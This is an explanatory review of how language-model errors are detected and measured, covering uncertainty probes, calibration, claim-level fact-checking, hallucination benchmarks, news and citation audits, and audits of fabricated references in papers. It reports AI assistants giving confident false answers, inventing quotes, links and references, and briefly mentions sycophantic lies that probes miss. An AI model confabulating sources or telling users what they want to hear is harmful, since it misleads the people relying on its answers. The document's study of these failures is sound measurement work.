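Semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same answer ten times, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They then tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors where the answers varied. The table shows the detectors' AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

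| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| P(True) | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.899 | 0.740 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.927 | 0.792 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions, plus a probe on a second model | 0.948 | 0.847 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, since Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by the same kind of grouping. For some other models, semantic entropy scored below 0.5, because correct answers sometimes vary a little and so look riskier than a falsehood that never changes. The drop in the other methods is more informative, because it shows that a repeated falsehood also resembles a known fact in the model's probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in its activations.

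In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between answers to the same question became much less common as models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors that remain, and a detector based on disagreement may miss a larger proportion of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

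Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest that the same association can lead a model to both correct and false answers. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly say that Obama studied there, but also wrongly say that he was born there. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as association-based if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers.

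In Llama 3 8B, 16% of the wrong answers were of this kind. Detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on them, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on other errors. The share was higher for well-known subjects, at about 29% of errors in the most popular group. Tests that use obscure questions may therefore overstate how well a detector works in everyday use. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly indicate whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether its answer is true.

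Models can also be certain but wrong about facts they get right in other circumstances. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of errors on such facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models repeat some of these high-certainty errors consistently across settings.

A second model can help detect confabulation because different models tend to repeat different falsehoods. When Qwen 2.5 14B repeated an error every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. This is why adding a probe on a second model improved every score in Tan and colleagues' tests of repeated errors. A second model would help less if both models had learned the same popular misconception from the same web pages.

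### Transfer to new subjects

A probe may learn incidental features of its training data instead of signs of error. If wrong trivia answers tend to be longer, for example, a probe can do well on trivia by measuring length and then fail on another subject. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such clues. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to tell whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the length of an answer nor the added word could show on its own whether the word was correct.

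With Gemma 2 2B, this probe scored 0.759 on the trivia questions it was trained for, slightly below the 0.769 of an ordinary probe. But on two question sets it had not seen, it scored 0.745 and 0.653, while the ordinary probe scored 0.654 and 0.541. Across three small models, probes trained with the new labels did better in five of six tests on unseen sets. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, which may explain part of the difference. The second unseen set, about obscure people and things, remained difficult, with the new probes scoring from 0.57 to 0.68 across the three models.

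A probe's performance also depends on its input. *TriLens* (2026) uses the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction at each layer instead of the activations themselves. When trained on one of four datasets and tested on another, it averaged 0.848, compared with 0.678 for a standard probe.

Probes need to be trained on long answers to work well on them. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Detecting other kinds of falsehood is harder still. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but those trained on ordinary factual statements failed to detect sycophantic lies, where the model tells users what they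 want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on each, which suggests that the main thing probes lack is varied training data.

### Cost and access

The best-performing methods often need access that only the developer of a commercial chatbot has.

| Method | What the checker must have | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The text only | One short request |
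| Semantic entropy, counting version | The text only | About ten more answers, and comparisons between them |
| First-token confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Probe on the model that wrote the answer | Its activations, and labelled examples for training | Almost none |
| Probe on a second model | The text, an open model and labelled examples | The second model must read the answer |

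Access to a model's activations does not guarantee better detection. In Li and colleagues' comparison, methods that use activations ranged from the best of all to barely better than chance, and on Llama 3.2 3B they did slightly worse on average than methods that use only token probabilities.

A probe can be run on a second model that reads the first model's answers, so the first model's weights aren't needed. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes' scores usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when applied to another model's answers. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge needed to recognise a true but obscure fact. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested the approach on answers based on supplied documents. Without further training, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on a new set of questions and answers, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on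 summaries.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Small models are usually not calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

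Some larger models have shown the same pattern. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study of answers to questions about radiology reports, Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its confidence 9 on 71%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124. Newer models have since replaced these.

The best evidence on newer models is *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 leading models in July 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the measure penalises confident errors heavily.

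Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and gives its actual chance of being right as its confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally did better, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Stated confidence can therefore be useful with some current models, but users need calibration results for the particular model they are using. Multiple-choice questions are easier to judge than open requests for references, since the right answer is always on the list.

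Calibration in English may not carry over to other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on an exam in several African languages. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 56 percentage points, compared with 43 points for confidence taken from token probabilities. In English the two methods were about equally well calibrated.

A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even when its activations contain a better estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from the activations, but that the pattern of activations behind the stated confidence was almost unrelated to that estimate. The researchers then adjusted the activations so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate, which made it much better calibrated.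 This adjustment requires access to the model's weights.

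## How is an answer checked against sources, and how often does it fail?

The usual method is to split an answer into single claims, look for evidence on each one and calculate the share that the evidence supports. The failure rate depends heavily on the task. On a hard test of factual recall in late 2026, the top-scoring model got about 12% of the questions wrong when it could not look anything up. In 2025, journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers about the news from AI assistants that search the web. A 2026 study found faults in 11.5% to 29.6% of the references in AI-written medical reviews, depending on the model.

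### Splitting an answer into claims

Many automatic checkers follow a procedure from *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long answers:

1. Split the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Search a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, for passages about each statement.
3. Decide whether the source supports the statement.
4. Divide the number of supported statements by the total.

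If A is the set of claims in an answer y, the score is:

f(y) = (number of claims in A that the source supports) / |A|

A model's overall score is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count either way.

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, and she disliked coffee." This contains five claims:

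| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Curie was born in 1867 | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Curie won the physics prize in 1903 | Nobel records agree | Supported |
| Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910 | Nobel records give 1911 | Contradicted |
| Curie disliked coffee | The search finds nothing | Unverifiable |

The score is 3/5, or 60%, because FActScore counts both of the last two claims as unsupported. A checker who left out the unverifiable claim would report 3/4, or 75%. The claim about coffee may be a confabulation, or it may be true and recorded somewhere the checker did not look.

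A model could score 100% by writing only that Curie was born in Warsaw, because the formula gives no credit for completeness. Wei, Yang and colleagues addressed this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a checker called SAFE. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, sends queries to Google Search and judges the claim from the results. The researchers then combined the share of supported claims, P, with a measure of completeness, R. If S is the number of supported claims and K is the number a reader would want, then:

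R = min(S / K, 1)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 10, the answer about Curie has P = 0.6 and R = 0.3, so F is 0.40. The one-claim answer has P = 1 and R = 0.1, so F is only 0.18.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the original method, lists three of that method's assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions fit birthplaces well, but a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong birthplace, and news reports from different days give different death tolls for the same earthquake.

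### How far to trust an automatic judge

Checking every claim by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a language model do it. One such system, SAFE, agreed with paid human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. A disagreement with a human checker is therefore weak evidence that the automatic checker is wrong.

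Newer systems can do very well on narrower tasks. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 270 medical references that experts had already judged. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), the model caught 60 of the 62 faulty references and correctly passed 98.6% of the sound ones, with about three false alarms. But checking whether a reference leads to the right article is easier than judging a claim about a complicated event.

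Even a fairly good judge can distort an error rate. If e is the true share of false claims, s is the share of false claims the judge catches and f is the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

For the judge that Obeso and colleagues used, s was 81% and f was 16%. With those figures, a model that gets 10% of its claims wrong would have a measured rate of 22.5%, and a model that made no errors would have one of 16%. Halving the true rate from 10% to 5% would lower the measured rate by only about three points. Someone who knows s and f can recover the true rate:

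e = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Without that correction, a low error rate may consist mostly of the judge's own mistakes.

### Errors against the world and errors against a document

A checker can compare an answer with the best available evidence about the world, or only with a document the user supplied. The same answer can fail on different claims in each test. Suppose the chatbot's sentences about Curie were a summary of a short article that gives her birthplace but not her birth year and misprints the date of her chemistry prize as 1910. The chatbot's claim about 1910 is faithful to the document, and its claim about 1867 is true but unsupported. The score is again 3/5, but only two of the three supported claims are the same as before.

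The two rates also measure different abilities, so a model could improve at one and get worse at the other. A question asked without a document tests what the model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. Summarizing requires no outside knowledge and tests whether the model adds to or distorts the text it was given.

Published error rates also depend on whether a test reports the share of claims that are false or counts a whole answer as a failure if it contains one false claim. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰), so the same model could have a published error rate of 2% or 33%.

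### Short factual questions

Short questions are the easiest to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one short answer each. GPT-4o and the Claude model of the time both got fewer than half right. Some of the reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced the set with 1,000 cleaned-up questions. A model's scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

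Such scores do not measure everyday error rates, because test designers select difficult questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, began with questions that interest many users and kept only those that were hard for models.

The best current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, on a question about the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

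If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the two main measures are:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a hallucination rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong.

### How a penalty changes the ranking

The table shows four of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, and how they would score if a wrong answer lost three points instead of one. The last four columns are calculated from the published rates, so they are approximate.

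| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | −108 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | −57 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | −50 |

Without a penalty, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie for first place. With a one-point penalty, Claude 4.1 Opus leads, and even Haiku overtakes GPT-5 despite knowing less than half as many answers. With a three-point penalty, Haiku comes first. (This assumes that the models would behave the same way under the harsher rule, though they might decline more often if the instructions mentioned it.)

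The right penalty depends on the use. A one-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile for a model that is more than 50% sure, which may suit a quiz but not a medical reference. The index also gives 0 to a model that refuses every question, so a useless model would have come fourth out of the 36 in the original test.

Models from late 2026 do much better. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of questions introduced in October 2026. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and 9% were partly correct or missing. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, was therefore about 57%.

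Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its score was no higher than 64, so it can't have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. It answered at most about 4% of the questions incorrectly and left roughly a third or more unanswered or only partly answered. Argon may be the better choice for someone who can look up the missing answers. If each error subtracted three points, Argon would score higher than Fable 5.2 as long as it answered about half of the questions correctly.

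A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%, probably because it declines to answer most questions.

### Better models or different questions?

Comparisons are most reliable when both models answer the same questions, as GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did on the earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Astra therefore declined to answer more often than Sol without getting fewer questions right.

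By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 declined only 6.6% of the questions. The two changes cancelled out, so the index stayed level. A developer could truthfully advertise the higher accuracy without mentioning the extra wrong answers.

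Comparing scores from before and after the October revision takes more care, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2's accuracy on the harder set was still 12 points higher than Fable 5.1's on the easier one, so that improvement is probably real.

Removing easy questions should hardly affect the hallucination rate, which ignores questions a model gets right, so the change of questions cannot plausibly explain how far the rate fell across Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro led the index in November 2025 with a score of 13 and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported, and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%.

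Memorised test answers are unlikely to explain much of the improvement. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and scores on the two groups differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

### Long answers, missing images and summaries

Evidence on long answers is older and comes mainly from developers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model made about one-sixth as many factual errors as o3, an earlier reasoning model, on open-ended prompts that included those from FActScore. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

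The same announcement described a test in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, so the right response was always to decline. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Scoring hardly depends on a judge's view of the facts, because any answer about a missing chart is baseless. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to admit when a task was impossible, so the drop may reflect better handling of missing inputs more than better handling of obscure facts.

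One of the main public measures of errors in summaries is the Hughes leaderboard, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes in its section on factuality. Vectara, the company that runs it, gives models documents to summarise and uses a classifier to look for content that the documents do not support. In late 2025 Vectara switched to longer and harder documents, and the error rates for several leading models rose from low single figures to more than 10%. The models had not become worse at summarising, so anyone who quotes a summary error rate should say which set of documents it came from.

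Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that penalises unsupported content more heavily. A panel of three judges grades each document a model produces. A document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material claim that the source files don't support. This avoids FActScore's assumption that every claim matters equally, but someone has to decide which unsupported claims are material.

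### News answers

The largest field test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences, and the broadcasters asked the assistants to use their reporting where possible. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinion added by the assistant.

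They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This is not the share of false answers, because an answer could also fail for giving no source or too little context. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and sourcing problems 31%. The assistants had similar accuracy but differed widely in sourcing:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
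| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Some cited sources had nothing to do with the answer. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was, it named Francis, who had died the month before, and cited the Wikipedia page about Yle. Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was pope but gave the date of his death in the same answer.

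Direct quotes had significant problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced three faulty quotes. Two appeared nowhere in the cited articles, and the third changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with words that the cited source correctly attributed to a Ukrainian minister. In another answer, Perplexity left out the quotation marks around copied words, which the American broadcaster NPR said could be considered plagiarism.

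The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The EBU links this readiness to answer with errors, citing tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In those tests, chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while they gave false information nearly twice as often.

One limitation is that the raters worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants used, and the broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies treat that material. The method also worked less well on the most difficult questions. Journalists often flagged answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which changed over time, and about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, which is partly a matter of opinion. They flagged far fewer answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

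The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

The test also changed between rounds. The first used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some of the improvement. Part of the gain came simply from adding links, since 25 answers in the first round cited no direct source, compared with one in the second.

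The EBU seems not to have repeated the study in 2026, and it was still citing the 2025 figures in July (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The assistants in the study ran on models that developers have since replaced, so the figures are weak evidence of today's rate.

In a smaller 2026 test, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbot results are encouraging for well-known falsehoods, but a chatbot can reject a false story and still link to a page that doesn't support its answer.

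### Finding the source of a quotation

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested citation more directly in February 2025. Researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in all. They asked the tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results.

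*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, found that AI search tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer, while Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

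These results include both misattribution and broken links. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, and it seems to have invented many of these addresses. Grok sometimes invented a link even after it had identified the right article, so a correct publisher and headline did not guarantee a working link.

Licensing agreements didn't ensure correct attribution. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper, and it gave no link for that one. Some other publishers had blocked the crawlers that the tools use to collect web pages. The tools could not be expected to find those publishers' articles, but they could have reported that they couldn't find them.

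The researchers ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to find the origin of a paragraph they already have. The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often citations fail in ordinary answers. It is better evidence that the eight tools as they were in early 2025, all of which have since changed, rarely indicated when a search had failed.

### Medical references

Shin and colleagues' 2026 study gives a more recent picture of citation by systems that can search. They had three models write 270 review articles on heart medicine with web search switched on, and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main database of medical papers. As Yesil Science reports, the share of faulty references was:

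| Model | Faulty references |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.6% |

Only 0.6% of the faulty references were fabrications, or at most about 15 of all 8,050 references. Another 77% were what the study calls misattributions, in which a valid PubMed number led to an entirely different article. The error rate did not differ significantly between heavily and lightly researched topics.

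In these misattributions, the named paper may still support the claim. A model might describe the right article and attach the wrong number, in which case a reader could still find the article by its title. It might also have taken a claim from one paper and cited another. Yesil Science describes the errors as real papers "cited for claims they never actually made", but a mismatched number is not enough to show that. A checker would have to read the article and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

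A check that only follows links would miss most of these errors, because a wrong PubMed number still opens a real page. The checker has to confirm that the number, title and authors belong to the same article, and then that the article supports the claim. Shin and colleagues studied only heart medicine, so the rates may differ in other fields. Artificial Analysis's tests could not have revealed this problem because they don't include a search tool.

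## How many fabricated references have reached papers and court filings?

Auditors have confirmed several thousand fabricated references in published papers, and the real total is probably much larger. The broadest estimate is about 147,000 in 2025, across four large collections of papers and preprints. Estimates depend heavily on method. In the same medical archive, one large audit implies about 27 times as many fabricated references per paper as another. A database of court decisions listed 2,334 cases involving false AI-generated material by November 2026.

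### How auditors check a reference

A large audit covers far more references than people could look up, so software does the first three steps:

1. Split each reference into authors, title, year, journal or conference, and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a PubMed number.
2. Search several databases for the title, and look up the identifier.
3. Compare the reference with the closest record, and flag it if they differ too much.
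4. Have a person search for each flagged work.

For the third step, Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 80 counts as a confirmed match. Naser's formula can therefore confirm a reference that is partly false. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, describe a reference that gave the correct title, year and DOI of a real paper on AI-generated code but named as its authors three prominent researchers who had not written it. It would get 60 points for the title, none for the authors and 20 for the year, and so pass with 80. A real reference with only the year wrong would also score 80. No cut-off can separate the two, so a person has to check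 them.

Searching carefully for a reference by hand is slow. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, first searched Google Scholar, then searched for the listed authors and the title separately, and repeated this in four other services. If they found nothing, they looked through the journal issue in which the work should have appeared.

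### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose one reference in 10,000 is fabricated, and a checker catches 99% of the fabricated ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the real ones. In a million references, the checker would catch 99 of the 100 fabricated ones but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 real ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

Real audits do somewhat better because they filter their flags in several rounds. Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. Automatic matching and a first round of manual coding left 464 candidates, and further searches confirmed 30 of these (6.5%) as fabricated. Some of the earlier flags came from errors in the data the auditors were using. Of 828 references whose authors did not match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the paper but garbled in the publisher's data file,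 where, for example, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

Several flagged references in one paper are much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single one, because software may misread one entry in a reference list but seldom misreads many. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked 2,950 conference papers that their software had flagged and found at least one fabricated reference in 295 of them. The share was 5% for papers with one flag and 61% for papers with four. All ten papers with nine or more flags contained a fabricated reference.

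Ready-made checking tools also raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had confirmed 71 of the references as sound, and the other 33 were fabricated or had another problem, such as a wrong DOI.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
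|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the sound references. At that rate, an author with 50 sound references would get about 14 false warnings. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the tools may rank differently on other documents. Still, an editor shouldn't reject a paper based on these flags alone.

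According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), the company GPTZero scanned 700,000 citations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for manual review. At five minutes each, checking them would take 750 hours.

### Two audits of 2.5 million papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces much of it. The audit covered 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PubMed number.

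Their software looked up each number and compared the record with the reference. Further filters then removed harmless mismatches. One filter was a language model that recognised, for example, informally shortened titles. The team searched four databases for the remaining titles and recorded a reference error if a title existed under another number, or a fabricated reference if it appeared in none of the databases.

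An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also reports a twelvefold increase in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

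Three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries and judged the system right 91% of the time, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references are real. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

In the other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four collections, including a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They searched for references by title, whether or not a reference had an identifier. The first search matched 95.1% of the references. After they removed non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and a Google Scholar search reduced that share further.

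Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide which of the remaining references were fabricated. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the normal rate of human and software error and attributed only the excess to AI. If u₀ is the old unmatched rate, uₜ is the rate in a later month and N is the number of references that month, then in simplified form:

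estimated fabricated references = (uₜ − u₀) × N

For example, if the rate rose from 1.0% to 1.3% in a month with a million references, the estimate would be 3,000. The table shows their results for August 2025, the last month of their arXiv data.

| Collection | Estimated share fabricated | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
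| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |

The total for 2025 is 146,932, on the assumption that the trends continued to the end of the year.

Both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. In an interview with Lin Zichen (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz attributed part of the delay to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually takes from submission to publication. But arXiv and SSRN post preprints without that delay, and their rates rose at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when AI tools began to search for and assemble references themselves. Neither audit tested these explanations.

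### Why the two counts differ

The totals cover different periods, since Topaz and colleagues included 2023 and early 2024, when fabricated references were rare. But the gap remains for PubMed Central alone in late 2025. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, while Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000.

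Much of the gap probably comes from the requirement for a PubMed number. A paper that does not exist has no number of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could detect a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's number. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) found that 54% of the references invented by the chatbots it tested had neither a DOI nor a PubMed number. In the *Lancet* audit, such references would have been in the excluded 23%, along with websites and books.

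The two teams also handled ordinary citation errors differently. Topaz and colleagues checked suspicious references one by one and discarded the doubtful ones, which keeps false alarms low but probably misses some fabrications. Their data begin in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they have no earlier period for comparison. Zhao and colleagues' subtraction removes ordinary errors only if nothing else changed after 2022. If authors began citing very recent preprints or other poorly indexed works more often, the excess would include those too.

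Their method also misses some fabrications. It accepts any reference with a real title, even if the author names are false. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 fabricated references, and 17 were of this kind. The method also accepts any title that several papers have cited, so it could miss an invented work that spread from one reference list to others.

Other evidence supports a link with AI. Across arXiv subfields, the estimated fabrication rate tended to be higher where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44). Denny and colleagues applied the same procedure to papers from 2021 to 2026 and confirmed fabricated references only in those from 2025 and 2026.

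The *Lancet* figure is therefore best treated as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as a better but less certain guide to the scale. Even by the higher estimate, fewer than 0.3% of references in PubMed Central are AI fabrications. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Evidently, most authors who use AI publish few or no invented references.

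### Conferences on language and computing

Fabricated references are more common in papers from the field that develops language models. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers presented at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, in 2024 and 2025. They found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had them.

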